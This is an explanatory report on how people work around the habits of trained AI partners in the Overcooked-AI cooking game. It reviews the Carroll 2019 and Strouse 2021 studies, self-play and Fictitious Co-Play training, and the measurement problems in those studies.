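# How people work around the habits of AI partners in Overcooked over repeated episodes

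## The game, the trained partners and what a study records

Overcooked-AI is a simplified two-player cooking game that researchers use to study how people work with computer partners. A person controls one cook, a trained program (the agent) controls the other, and both earn the same points for every soup they serve. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, adapted it from the commercial video game Overcooked because they wanted a task that makes coordination difficult. It has since become a standard test, and Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, count more than 700 papers that use it to study zero-shot coordination, working with a partner one has never met or trained with.

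Trained agents have habits, regular behaviours that persist even when they do not suit the human partner. An agent may always walk round the kitchen in the same direction, or fill only one of two pots. People often respond with a workaround, a change in their own play that makes the habit less of a problem. How well this works depends on the kitchen, how the agent learned to play and how long the two play together.

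### The rules

The kitchen is a small grid of tiles. Players walk on the floor tiles; the other tiles hold counters, pots, onion dispensers, dish dispensers and a serving point. Time advances in short, equal timesteps, and at each one a player takes one of six actions: move up, down, left or right, stay still, or interact. The effect of interacting depends on the tile in front of the player and what the player is carrying. For example, an empty-handed player at an onion dispenser picks up an onion, and a player carrying an onion to a pot drops it in. A player can carry only one item at a time.

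A soup needs three onions. Once the third is in the pot, the soup cooks for 20 timesteps. A player then lifts it out with an empty dish and carries it to the serving point. Each delivery earns both players 20 points, so a score of 200 means ten soups. Each of these tasks is called a subtask, and two players save time by dividing them. For example, one can fetch a dish while the other starts filling a second pot.

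Two players cannot occupy the same tile or walk through each other, so in a corridor one tile wide, a player who stays put blocks the other completely. If each blocks the other and neither gives way, the stand-off can last until the episode (one timed game in one kitchen) ends.

Raw scores from different studies are rarely comparable because episode lengths differ. Zhang and colleagues used 200 timesteps. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) used 300 (one minute) in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, and Carroll and colleagues used 400. Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies*, chose 2,400 (four minutes), partly to see more of how a team adapts within one game. Some other differences don't affect play, such as Strouse and colleagues' use of tomatoes instead of onions.

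### Five kitchens

Carroll and colleagues tested their agents in five layouts, and researchers still use all five in 2026.

Cramped Room is a small room with one pot, where either player can do every subtask and the two collide easily. Asymmetric Advantages puts the players in separate rooms, with two pots that both can reach. In one room the onions are close to the pots and the serving point is far away; in the other the reverse is true. The players cannot collide, and the difficulty is in seeing that one should mostly fill pots while the other mostly serves.

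Coordination Ring is a narrow loop of floor around a central counter. Players have to travel between the bottom left and top right corners. Clockwise and anticlockwise routes work equally well, as long as both players go the same way so that they don't meet head on.

Forced Coordination also separates the players, but it gives one the onions and dishes and the other the pots and the serving point. The first player has to pass the onions and dishes to the second across a counter. Neither can serve a soup alone, so the person cannot make up for an agent that stops working.

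Counter Circuit is a longer loop, and as in the Ring, the players have to coordinate which way they walk round it. One player can make soup alone by walking the whole loop, but a pair does better by passing onions across the middle counter, a plan that Carroll and colleagues call non-obvious.

### How the partners learn

Most agents in these studies learn by reinforcement learning. The agent plays a very large number of episodes, and a training procedure adjusts its parameters (the numbers that determine its actions) so that actions leading to high scores become more likely. The main training methods differ in who plays the other cook.

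In self-play, the agent trains only with copies of itself. This approach produced programs that beat human experts at Go, and it needs no recordings of people. But the agent never has to deal with anyone who plays differently.

In population training, the agent practises with many different artificial partners. Sometimes the whole population learns together, and Strouse and colleagues point out that its members then tend to converge on one way of playing. In other versions, such as their Fictitious Co-Play, the partners train separately beforehand.

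To train an agent with a human model, researchers first train a program to imitate recordings of people playing together, then train the agent with that imitation as its partner. Carroll and colleagues called the resulting agent PPO_BC, and Strouse and colleagues called their version BCP. The imitations are crude. Carroll and colleagues' 2019 imitations sometimes got stuck walking into each other, so the team made them take a random action after three timesteps in the same position. Both teams also set aside part of the recordings to build a second imitation, a human proxy, which stands in for people in simulated tests.

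### Where private conventions come from

A convention is one of several ways to coordinate that score equally well. Suppose a self-play agent in Coordination Ring happens to go clockwise slightly more often early in training. Its partner is a copy and does the same, those episodes go well, and training strengthens the tendency. The agent soon rarely meets a cook coming the other way, so it gets little practice responding to one.

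Zhang and colleagues looked for this in a group of agents, each trained separately by self-play. They examined what each agent did when it stood in the bottom left corner of Coordination Ring, facing up and holding an onion. Some preferred to move up, which starts a clockwise circuit, and others to move right, which starts an anticlockwise one. Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023) found in their Overcooked study, *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, that people differ from one another too. A person playing with a self-play agent for the first time cannot know which way it will go.

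Researchers estimate the damage by pairing agents that trained separately, a test called cross-play. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) trained ten self-play agents for each layout. They then repeated the training, changing only the situations in which episodes began, which they took from games between different agents. Each agent still practised only with a copy of itself.

| Layout | Ordinary training: with own copy | Ordinary training: with a stranger | Varied starts: with own copy | Varied starts: with a stranger |
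|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

*Average points per episode in the tests by Gessler and colleagues.*

Since no agent had trained with any other, Gessler and colleagues conclude that most of the failure with strangers comes from unfamiliar situations and little from incompatible conventions. This is convincing for Forced Coordination, where the gap between scores with a copy and with a stranger shrank from 61 points to 8. It is less convincing for Coordination Ring, where 71 points of a 118-point gap remained and the agents had also become better players in general. The size of the gap also depends on the implementation. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang,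 Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports 287 points with a copy and only 41 with a stranger in Coordination Ring, and a clear gap even in Cramped Room (253 against 187).

The two causes call for different responses from the human player. If the two players' directions clash, they collide, and stepping aside may be enough to end it. An unfamiliar situation can leave the agent doing nothing useful. Gessler and colleagues saw this when they tried the agents that Carroll and colleagues had put online. In Cramped Room, once a human player had left plates on several counters, the agents stood in corners or repeatedly put down and picked up the same onion. Yet in this layout, the self-play agents that Gessler and colleagues trained did almost as well with unfamiliar agents as with copies of themselves. Tests that only pair agents with each other may well miss problems that people cause by leaving objects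 on counters.

### Habits and workarounds

This report sorts the agents' habits into four kinds. An agent may block the other player by standing or walking where that player needs to go. It may freeze, or loop through a few actions that achieve nothing. It may ignore a pot or a subtask, for example by never fetching dishes. Or it may keep taking the same route even when the other player is in the way.

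Workarounds can be grouped in a similar way. A player can give way by stepping back or waiting until the agent has passed, or can reroute, usually along a longer path. A player can also take over work the agent neglects, such as filling a pot it leaves empty, or adopt the agent's plan, for instance by walking clockwise because the agent always does.

These categories are a reading aid, not a standard scheme, and real play does not always fit them. An agent that waits at one pot while the other stands empty is both freezing and ignoring a pot. Clearing away a stray plate to get a stuck agent moving again does not fit any of the four workarounds well. The layout also limits which workarounds a player can use. Cramped Room has little space for rerouting, and in Forced Coordination nobody can take over work on the far side of the counter.

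Giving way loses the player a few timesteps at every encounter for as long as the agent's habit lasts. Adopting the agent's plan can end the collisions, but the player has to work out that plan and then give up their own.

### Why a frozen agent matters

In most of these studies the agent is frozen, meaning its parameters do not change while people play with it. Carroll and colleagues described their own agents as static and listed adapting to the player during the game as future work. A frozen agent can still react to where the person is standing, and some agents have a memory component that lets them respond to earlier events in the episode. But a frozen agent does not learn from one episode to the next, so if a team plays differently in its tenth episode than in its first, and the difference lasts, the change has come from the person.

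*CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (McDonald and Gonzalez, 2026) reports data from 23 people who each played 20 episodes in Cramped Room with one fixed self-play agent. The team's score hardly changed, but the people gradually delivered a larger share of the soups. McDonald and Gonzalez present the study as a demonstration of their software, not a definitive experiment, so it is more useful as an illustration than as evidence about players in general.

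Players get used to the keys and learn the recipe with any partner, so a change in how they play is not necessarily a workaround. To tell the two apart, a study has to keep the same person with the same agent for several episodes, ideally with a comparison group, and many studies do not. Zhang and colleagues had each participant play a single episode with each of six kinds of agent. For each kind, they drew one agent at random from eight that had been trained separately, so two participants who met the same kind may have met different conventions. This is a sensible way to compare how training methods perform with new partners, but it gives a player little chance to learn any one agent's habits.

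### Score, opinions and movements

Every study records the score, in points or soups delivered. Scores are easy to compare within a study and hard to dispute, but they measure the team as a whole. In McDonald and Gonzalez's study, scores stayed flat even though who did the serving changed. The score also doesn't show what the person wanted. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a player who dislikes onions and wants to cook tomato soup in a kitchen where onion soup is quicker. A partner that keeps adding onions may raise the score but spoil that player's plan.

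Ratings and comments record how the partnership felt to the player, and the questions vary between studies. Strouse and colleagues asked after every second episode which of the last two partners the player preferred, and how strongly. In the user study for *CooT* (2025), players dragged pictures of the agents into order from best to worst. Zhang and colleagues asked for agreement with several statements, such as "The agent frequently got in my way", while Kang and colleagues used a single statement about coordinating well as a team. Li and colleagues added questions on workload and trust. A ranking doesn't show why a player preferred one partner, and a rating given after the episode doesn't show when things went wrong. Free comments sometimes provide these details, as when one participant told Strouse and colleagues that some partners seemed to get "stuck" until the participant moved out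 of their way.

Movement logs store the players' positions and actions at each timestep, and researchers derive measures from them. Kang and colleagues divided the number of blocked attempts to move by the number of deliveries. Strouse and colleagues measured how much of an episode each player spent moving, reasoning that more movement may mean fewer collisions. They also measured how evenly each player used the two pots.

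A log doesn't show why a player made a move. A person who stands still may be giving way, waiting for soup or thinking. Carroll and colleagues found many games in which people hardly tried to cook and mainly watched the agent or got in its way. They suspected that these players were testing where the agent would fail, and they left the games out of their main analysis. Collision counts can also hide workarounds. Once a player has learned to keep clear of an agent that never yields, the collisions stop, and the log can look much like one from an episode with a partner that does yield.

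## Self-play agents that would not give way (2019)

Carroll and colleagues doubted that the success of self-play in competitive games such as Go would carry over to games in which the person is a teammate. An agent trained with copies of itself learns to rely on the other player choosing well. In a two-player zero-sum game, an opponent's mistakes only improve the agent's result, but a teammate's mistakes lower the score they share. In the paper's small example, an agent picks a branch because it assumes its partner will then make the best move, which would earn the team 8 points. The partner makes a worse move, and the team gets 1 point, the lowest possible score.

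The 2019 study compared agents trained without any human play to agents trained on an imitation of it, first in simulation and then with 60 people.

### The imitation and the agent trained with it

The recordings came from pairs of people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each pair played for about 1,200 timesteps per layout. The team discarded games that ended early or scored below roughly what one person could manage alone, leaving 12 to 17 games per layout.

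The researchers randomly split these games into two halves, one for PPO_BC's training partner and one for the human proxy. They trained several imitations on each half by behaviour cloning, in which a program learns to predict a person's next action from a description of the kitchen. Because they had so few recordings, they chose by hand what the description included, such as the positions of the nearest onion, dish and pot relative to the player. They picked a proxy that scored slightly higher than the training partner because they expected a real person to play better than an imitation.

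When the imitations played with copies of themselves, most did about as well as an average person in Cramped Room, Asymmetric Advantages and Coordination Ring. They did much worse in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, which affects how to interpret the results with people.

Training PPO_BC, the human-model agent, with the first imitation from the start worked badly in most layouts. The imitation could earn points alone, and the agent learned to leave the scoring to it. The team therefore began with self-play, pairing the agent with a copy of itself, and gradually replaced the copy with the imitation. They skipped the self-play stage in Forced Coordination, where neither cook can score alone.

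The two main alternatives to PPO_BC were an ordinary self-play agent and an agent produced by population-based training. In the population-based method, three agents practised with one another, and the procedure periodically replaced the weakest with a copy of the best, with slightly altered training settings. Strouse and colleagues later suggested that three agents were too few and that the population may have lost its variety. The 2019 results for the population-based agent are therefore weak evidence about population training in general.

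### Tests with a simulated person

Each agent played with the human proxy. For comparison, the team trained another agent with the proxy to estimate how well a partner could do after practising with the exact player it would meet.

The self-play and population-based agents scored very well when paired with agents like themselves and far worse with the proxy. They struggled to match even the score the first imitation got as the proxy's partner. PPO_BC outscored both and came closer to the agent that had trained with the proxy. That agent scored much more than the self-play agent with the same partner, so the self-play agent's low score can't be explained by the proxy being a poor player who would drag down any team.

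However, the test favoured PPO_BC. Its training partner and the proxy were the same kind of program, trained on recordings from the same pool, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the two imitations were probably closer to each other than to a real person. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) warns that agents trained with such imitations can exploit a proxy test without playing as well with real people, and it leaves them out of its own proxy tests for that reason.

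### Sixty people, one agent each

For the user study, Carroll and colleagues recruited 60 people on Mechanical Turk and paired each person with one kind of agent, either self-play, population-based or PPO_BC. Everyone played all five layouts in the same order. Each episode took about a minute.

People scored higher with PPO_BC than with either of the other agents. An analysis of variance found that scores differed among the three agents (F(2,224) = 6.49, p < .01), and follow-up comparisons put PPO_BC ahead of self-play (p = .01) and the population-based agent (p < .01). PPO_BC was ahead in three layouts and roughly level with the better of the other agents in the remaining two. In some layouts, a person playing with PPO_BC outscored two people playing together.

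The result is less secure than the p-values suggest. The main analysis leaves out the 41 uncooperative games described earlier. With those games included, PPO_BC still beat the population-based agent, but its lead over self-play narrowly missed significance (p = .06). The overall test then gave F(2,250) = 4.10, which the paper reports as p < .01, although that value corresponds to about p = .018. The analysis also appears to count episodes as separate observations, since 60 people could not otherwise yield 224 residual degrees of freedom. One player's five episodes are not independent, and because each person met only one agent, a few strong players in one group could skew the comparison.

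Leaving out the uncooperative games is reasonable for measuring teamwork, but it makes blocking harder to study. The researchers had to judge by eye which players were blocking the agent on purpose.

One reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that published the study by Carroll and colleagues, also noted that in the submitted version the error bars were clearly apart in only two layouts. Another pointed out that a fixed order of layouts may produce learning effects from one layout to the next. The order was the same for every agent, so it does not obviously favour one of them, but a difference between two layouts could partly reflect practice.

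Strouse and colleagues' 2021 study, which used new agents and 114 people, found higher scores with a human-model agent than with a self-play agent, as in the 2019 data.

### Three habits and what people did about them

The 2019 paper's most useful material on workarounds is a short set of observations from watching the games. Carroll and colleagues say they are speculating here, and they do not report how many players encountered each habit, how often it occurred or how quickly anyone responded.

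In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agents used only the top pot, while people used both. Once the top pot held a soup, the agent waited for the person to serve it, but the person had decided to fill the bottom pot, so the agent stood idle. PPO_BC learned to use either pot depending on the situation. Strouse and colleagues later measured a strong preference for one pot in several other kinds of agent. A player could run the bottom pot alone and accept an idle partner, or clear the top pot first to give the agent something to do. The second is probably better, but the player has to realise that the agent is waiting for them. The paper does not report which option people chose.

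In Coordination Ring, the self-play and population-based agents could usually handle only one direction of movement, clockwise or anticlockwise, in a given part of the task. People had no such fixed preference, so they often collided with the agent repeatedly until the people gave way. An agent's direction might also differ between parts of the task, which would make it harder to work around. If it went one way with an onion and the other way with a soup, a player would have to learn both directions.

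PPO_BC did not always give way either. It took the shorter path when carrying a dish to collect a soup, even if a person was standing in it, but tended to adapt to the person's chosen route when carrying onions to the pots. The authors describe this as an ability to both lead and follow. Players still have to step aside sometimes, but less often.

The third habit appeared in Cramped Room. After lifting a soup from the pot, the self-play and population-based agents always delivered it by moving right, then down, then interacting with the serving point. A person standing in the top right corner blocked this route. The agents could still have delivered the soup by choosing down, right, down, then interact, which takes one more action because the cook arrives facing sideways and has to turn towards the serving point. Instead, they kept trying the blocked route.

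Here the paper describes people learning the agent's route and making sure they were not in the corner when it needed to pass. In Coordination Ring, a person can give way by reacting to a collision, but in this case the player has to recognise that an agent lifting a soup is about to move right, and leave the corner before it does. Once the player knows this, the workaround takes almost no effort.

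The population-based agents failed in similar ways to the self-play agents, but the specific failures differed, so a workaround that a player had learned with one agent might not work with another.

### What a stand-off can cost

The following figures are invented to show the scale of the problem; they are not measurements from the study.

Suppose a person meets a self-play agent head on ten times during a 400-timestep episode in Coordination Ring. Each time, the person waits six timesteps before giving way and then spends four backing off to let the agent pass. This takes 100 timesteps in total, a quarter of the episode. At the speed of the 2019 study, each stand-off would last only a second and a half, so a player could lose this much time without feeling that they had hesitated. The agent would also lose time, since it makes no progress while the person waits.

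If the person walks in the agent's direction from the start, none of these stand-offs occurs. A person who works out the direction after three stand-offs loses 30 timesteps and saves 70. Someone who needs seven stand-offs to work it out saves only 30 timesteps in that episode, but could save all 100 in the next one.

Real savings would be smaller if following the agent made some trips longer, or if the agent changed direction depending on what it was carrying. But the example shows that much of the benefit of learning a habit comes in later episodes on the same layout, and people in the 2019 study moved on to a different one.

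### Did people adapt, or was the proxy a poor stand-in?

PPO_BC's lead over the self-play agent was smaller with people than with the proxy. Carroll and colleagues guess that this is because people adapt. Unlike the proxy, people can work out how to get good play from a self-play agent. Adapting helps them less with PPO_BC, because there is less to work out.

This is plausible, and the Cramped Room observation supports it. But a person can outperform the proxy in a stand-off without learning anything about the agent. The proxy had no special way of yielding beyond the random-action rule described earlier. A random action might not move it out of the way, and afterwards it went back to imitating. A person can step back at the first collision, even in their first encounter with the agent.

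Direct evidence also shows that cloned players were poor substitutes for people. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* compares games played by cloned players with games played by people in Asymmetric Advantages, Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, and reports that the cloned players covered only part of what people did. *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (2024) reports that players cloned from the small human dataset stay in one spot most of the time. A partner like that would be a serious obstacle in a narrow kitchen, especially for an agent that does not walk round it. The quality of cloned players evidently varies, though, as Strouse and colleagues found that theirs did not need the random-action rule.

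A weak proxy could also have narrowed the gap. PPO_BC had trained with a program much like the proxy, so it was better prepared for the simulated test than for people. Its lead would then shrink with human partners even if their adaptation did not help the self-play agent.

Problems on individual layouts suggest the same thing. In Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, according to the paper, the imitation was a very poor model of a person, so PPO_BC had trained with a partner unlike real players. In one of the two starting positions in Asymmetric Advantages, training had gone badly and the agent left most of the hard work to its partner. Averaging over layouts like these would reduce PPO_BC's lead when playing with people for reasons unrelated to learning.

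After the user study, the researchers improved the training settings and updated the simulated results but did not repeat the user study, according to an appendix to the paper. People therefore played with slightly different agents from those in the simulated comparison, which may explain some of the difference between the two sets of results.

The 2019 data cannot settle the matter, because the study did not follow anyone through several episodes in one layout, and the paper does not compare the beginning of an episode with its end. A proper test would give some people the self-play agent and others PPO_BC, and have each person play the same layout repeatedly. If the paper is right, scores should rise faster with the self-play agent. Collision counts like those Kang and colleagues collected in 2026 would help to show whether fewer stand-offs explained the faster rise. McDonald and Gonzalez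 did record repeated episodes, but with only one agent.

People very probably did adapt to some extent. As an explanation of the smaller gap, however, the weak proxy has more evidence behind it.

### Why agents loop and freeze

The self-play agents of 2019 kept walking into people who were in their way because they had no memory. Their networks took in only the current state of the kitchen (the positions of the players and objects and the contents of the pots) and produced a probability for each action. When a person blocked an agent's move, almost nothing in that state changed, so the network produced almost the same probabilities and the agent was likely to try the same move again. Usually the person had to move before the agent did anything different.

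The loops were worst when neither player's actions involved any chance. Carroll and colleagues also built planners, programs that search ahead for the best sequence of actions instead of learning by trial. One planner used the first imitation to predict its partner's moves. To keep the search manageable, the researchers made both the planner and its partner always choose their most likely or best action. The planner did well when it had an exact model of its partner. When it planned for the first imitation but played with the proxy, a wrong prediction could leave both players where they were. The planner would then repeat the same prediction and action, and the proxy would respond as before. These loops often lasted for the rest of the episode, and the pair scored little or nothing. A planner with the wrong human model could do much worse than one with the right model, so adding a human model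 does not automatically improve play.

The cloned players repeated themselves in the same way, which is why they needed the random-action rule. The self-play agents had no similar rule to get them unstuck when they played with a person.

Repetition explains why an agent stays stuck. The agent starts doing something useless partly because it never encountered the situation in training. Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, found that trained agents could fail when someone left irrelevant dishes on the counters. Their explanation is that an agent that has found a good way to score has little reason to explore the rest of the game, and a partner who behaves differently can lead it into unfamiliar situations.

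Researchers wrote a set of short tests, each with an obvious right answer. In one, a soup is standing on a counter and the agent should deliver it. In another, the agent is blocking a partner who is determined to get past, and it should move. None of the trained agents scored above 65 per cent, even though they had practised with imitations of people. Starting training episodes from situations in recorded human games improved the test results, but average scores with simulated partners stayed the same or fell. An agent's average score can therefore be a poor guide to how it handles unusual situations.

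Gessler and colleagues took this idea further in 2025, using a small guessing game to show that unfamiliar situations can cause failures even when no conventions clash. One player sees a cat or a dog and presses a button, which lights a numbered bulb. Whichever button the first player chooses, the second player can tell which animal it was from whether the number is odd or even, so the two have no convention to agree on. Agents trained by self-play still failed with new partners, because the second player had learned only about the few bulbs that its training partner used.

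In Overcooked, a slightly different path or a pause can put an agent in a state it has not seen before, as an unfamiliar bulb can. Gessler and colleagues attribute most of the failures between strangers to such states, based on the varied-start training described in the previous section. For that training, they saved every tenth state from games between their agents and repeated the collection ten times. In Counter Circuit, some pairs of ordinary agents had scored well while others failed entirely. After training from varied starts, no pair failed entirely.

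The finding also makes more plausible an explanation that Carroll and colleagues had raised but thought unlikely, that PPO_BC may have done better because its erratic training partner led it into a wider range of situations, whether or not that partner resembled a person. They acknowledged that training on a sufficiently wide set of states might recover most of the lost performance. Such training did recover much of it when agents played with other agents, but Gessler and colleagues did not repeat the test with people.

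In a later test, one of the 2019 agents froze when its partner offered it onions over the counter, so a person's sensible attempt to help can stop the agent.

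## Fictitious Co-Play and asking people which partner they prefer (2021)

The human-model agent of 2019 worked better with people than the self-play agents did, but it needed recordings of people to train with. Such recordings are expensive to collect and can raise privacy concerns, so Strouse and colleagues at DeepMind developed a method that doesn't use them, called Fictitious Co-Play. They reasoned that an agent that has practised with enough different partners should be able to treat a person as another unfamiliar partner. They also asked the people in their study which partners they preferred, and the answers did not always match the scores.

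### Ninety-six practice partners

In the first of two training stages, the researchers trained 32 agents independently by self-play. The agents differed only in their random seed, which sets an agent's initial parameters. Each agent trained for a billion timesteps, and the program saved a copy, called a checkpoint, every ten million. The researchers then kept three of the roughly 100 copies of each agent: the untrained one from the start, the finished expert, and whichever copy came closest to half the expert's score. This gave them 96 partners from 32 training runs.

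In the second stage, they froze these partners and trained one new agent with them. For each episode the program drew a partner at random, and only the new agent's parameters changed. If S(π, p) is the average score of an agent π with a partner p, training searches for the π that maximises

(1/96) × [S(π, p₁) + S(π, p₂) + … + S(π, p₉₆)].

Game theorists call such an agent a best response to the pool. This average weights untrained and expert partners equally, so the agent has to do well with weak players too.

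Because the partners are frozen, only the new agent can adapt. When a whole population learns together, two agents that keep colliding can both change until they share a habit. If a frozen partner always walks clockwise, the new agent has to fit in with it. The new agent also had a memory component, unlike the self-play agents of 2019. The word "fictitious" comes from fictitious self-play, an older method for competitive games that has agents practise against past versions of their opponents.

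The seeds are meant to produce different conventions, such as walking clockwise or anticlockwise. An agent that has practised with both kinds of partner can't rely on either convention. But changing the seed does not guarantee much variety. Zhang and colleagues measured how much the partners within each of several pools disagreed about what to do in the same situation, on a scale where 0 means they all behave alike. A Fictitious Co-Play pool averaged 0.31 over the five layouts. A pool from the 2023 method of Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, which trains partners to differ from one another, averaged 0.43.

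The checkpoints supply partners with different levels of skill. An untrained cook acts more or less at random, stands in corridors and rarely finishes a subtask, so the new agent has to walk round it and do most of the cooking. A half-trained cook helps a little but is slow or unreliable. By training with them, the agent in effect practises some of the workarounds that people would otherwise have to use on it.

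All 96 partners were trained for the same reward, though, so none was trained to pursue anything other than points. This later proved a weakness with players who preferred to cook tomato soup, as *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* describes.

### Why weak partners help

To find out which kind of variety mattered, Strouse and colleagues trained versions of the agent with different pools of partners. One version used only the 32 experts, without their past checkpoints. In others, they varied the design of the partners' networks, giving some no memory and some much smaller layers. They tested every version with a human proxy, a varied set of self-play agents from outside the pool, and untrained agents.

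| Partners in training | With the human proxy | With varied self-play agents | With untrained agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts and past checkpoints | 10.6 | 11.2 | 8.6 |
| Experts only | 4.7 | 6.9 | 1.0 |
| Experts and past checkpoints, mixed designs | 9.9 | 11.1 | 8.4 |
| Experts only, mixed designs | 7.0 | 8.6 | 3.2 |

*Average soups delivered per 540-timestep episode over the five layouts, from the tests by Strouse and colleagues.*

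When past checkpoints were removed from the set of training partners, deliveries with the human proxy fell from 10.6 to 4.7. Including partners of different designs made up part of the loss, but added nothing when the checkpoints were already there. The result with untrained agents is the least surprising, because the full version had practised with partners of that sort.

Removing the checkpoints also shrinks the pool from 96 partners to 32, but another of the paper's tests makes it unlikely that the smaller pool explains the drop. An agent trained with only four self-play agents and their checkpoints, 12 partners in all, still delivered 8.4 soups with the proxy, far more than the agent trained with 32 experts. Adding more self-play agents helped up to about 32 and made little difference after that (10.8 soups with 128). The researchers removed the untrained and half-trained partners together,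 so the experiment doesn't show which kind helped more.

Strouse and colleagues explain the benefit in terms of skill, since an agent should be able to help beginners as well as experts. Gessler and colleagues' work on unfamiliar situations suggests a second reason. A cook who acts at random leaves the kitchen in states that two experts would never produce, so the new agent practices in many more states. Gessler and colleagues did not test this explanation on Fictitious Co-Play, and the two reasons are hard to separate because real beginners also leave kitchens in odd states.

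Movement logs from the human study show that people stood still for much of each episode. Agents trained only with other skilled agents had rarely trained with a partner that did this, but the Fictitious Co-Play agent had trained with such partners.

The method has been less successful in harder layouts. Gessler and colleagues tried it in 2025 on six new layouts in which only one player can see which recipe to cook. With unfamiliar partners, the agents averaged between 1 and 46 points per episode, while self-play agents paired with their own copies scored around 150 or more. The researchers suspected that their pool of partners was too small.

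### The study with 114 people

Strouse and colleagues recruited 114 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. After instructions and a solo practice episode, each person played 20 one-minute episodes, four on each of the five layouts. The researchers shuffled the order of the layouts and the partners.

The five kinds of partner were the Fictitious Co-Play agent, its experts-only version, a self-play agent, a human-model agent (BCP) and a population-play agent from a group of 32 agents that had learned together. After every two episodes, players rated their preference between the last two partners on a five-point scale. Players also earned ten cents for every soup, so they had a reason to value a partner that scored well.

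Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered the most soups on average, and no other kind of partner clearly beat it on any single layout. People also preferred it to each of the others.

| Fictitious Co-Play compared with | Difference in deliveries | Difference in preference |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | t = 12.3, p < 0.001 | t = 4.9, p < 0.001 |
| Population play | t = 8.2, p < 0.001 | t = 2.5, p = 0.011 |
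| Human-model agent (BCP) | t = 7.8, p < 0.001 | t = 2.0, p = 0.047 |
| Experts-only version | t = 14.4, p < 0.001 | t = 3.0, p = 0.003 |

*Test results reported by Strouse and colleagues. A larger t means stronger evidence of a difference, not necessarily a larger difference.*

The evidence on preference is much weaker than the evidence on score, partly because each player made only ten comparisons. Five kinds of partner form ten possible pairs, so a player compared each pair only once on average. The preference for Fictitious Co-Play over the human-model agent is also barely significant. The paper describes a correction for multiple comparisons for deliveries but not for preferences, and a strict correction for four comparisons would make this preference non-significant.

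The human-model agent could also have been better. Strouse and colleagues trained their imitations of people on about 12,000 timesteps of play per layout, compared with about 18,000 in the study by Carroll and colleagues, and the imitations were again poor in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit. Shah, a co-author of the 2019 study, argued more generally in the *Alignment Newsletter* that a Fictitious Co-Play agent trains without human data, so it cannot learn the quirks of human play that a partner could use to work faster. A human-model agent could learn them, at least in theory. In the 2021 results, the benefit of training with varied partners outweighed that loss, but a better imitation might have narrowed the gap between the two agents.

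Researchers now use Fictitious Co-Play mostly as a baseline. In the 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues, 73 people scored higher with the researchers' new agent than with a Fictitious Co-Play agent. Like the 2021 agent, the new agent trained with partners taken from early, middle and late checkpoints of separate self-play runs.

### Equal scores, unequal preferences

People in the study preferred the human-model agent to the population-play agent (p = 0.003), although teams with the two agents did not differ significantly in deliveries.

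The difference in score between the human-model agent and population play was small as well as not significant. Every kind of partner played about the same number of episodes, so the t values for deliveries are roughly proportional to the differences in soups delivered. Fictitious Co-Play led population play by 8.2 on this scale and the human-model agent by 7.8, which puts the human-model agent ahead of population play by about 0.4. The human-model agent led self-play by 4.5, more than ten times as much. People therefore had almost nothing to gain in points or pay by choosing the human-model agent over population play.

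Participants may not have been able to detect small differences in score between partners. The average bonus was $6.74, or about 67 soups in 20 episodes, between three and four per episode. A partner that adds half a soup on average will often produce the same count as one that doesn't. A player who has delivered three soups with each of two partners has to choose between them on other grounds, such as how often each one got in the way.

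Two teams can also get the same score even though their human players spend the episode differently. Suppose one agent cooks quickly but never gives way, so the player spends a good part of the minute backing out of corridors. Another agent cooks more slowly but leaves the player room to contribute. If both teams deliver three soups, the second player might still enjoy the episode more, having spent it cooking instead of working around the agent.

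This may be what separated the human-model agent from the population-play agent, but that is a guess. The human-model agent had trained with an imitation of people, including their pauses, so it may have been easier to play alongside. The paper does not compare how often players had to yield to each agent. One player's comment gives the guess some support. The player liked partners that would accept tomatoes and plates handed to them, and found it difficult when a partner worked independently.

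Fictitious Co-Play was the most consistently preferred partner overall, but people sometimes preferred a different one in Asymmetric Advantages and Forced Coordination, where the players cannot collide. This also hints that part of the agent's appeal was that it kept out of people's way, which would not matter in those layouts. The evidence is only suggestive because the differences on single layouts are based on few comparisons.

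A study in a different game supports the idea that people judge agents on more than the score. In *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022) had people play Coins, in which two players collect coins of two colours. A player earns one point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses two points. After each episode, people rated how warm, well-intentioned, competent and intelligent the agent seemed. After every two episodes, they answered the same kind of preference question as in the Fictitious Co-Play study, which McKee also worked on. The ratings helped predict which agents people preferred, even after allowing for the score.

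In the first of the three experiments, people preferred a selfish agent that made random moves half the time to an equally selfish one that played efficiently. This makes sense in Coins because a clumsy rival takes fewer of your coins. The finding only partly applies to Overcooked, where players share every point and an efficient partner can't gain at the person's expense. An Overcooked agent that seems selfish may just be following a fixed route. Still, an agent that pushes through a corridor may well seem inconsiderate to the person who has to back out of it.

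Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own, is closer to Overcooked because the players win or lose together. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) reports on 241 people who each played four games with one agent and four with another. They did not necessarily like the agents that scored better with unfamiliar agents, which counts against using simulated scores to predict preference.

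### Movement and pots

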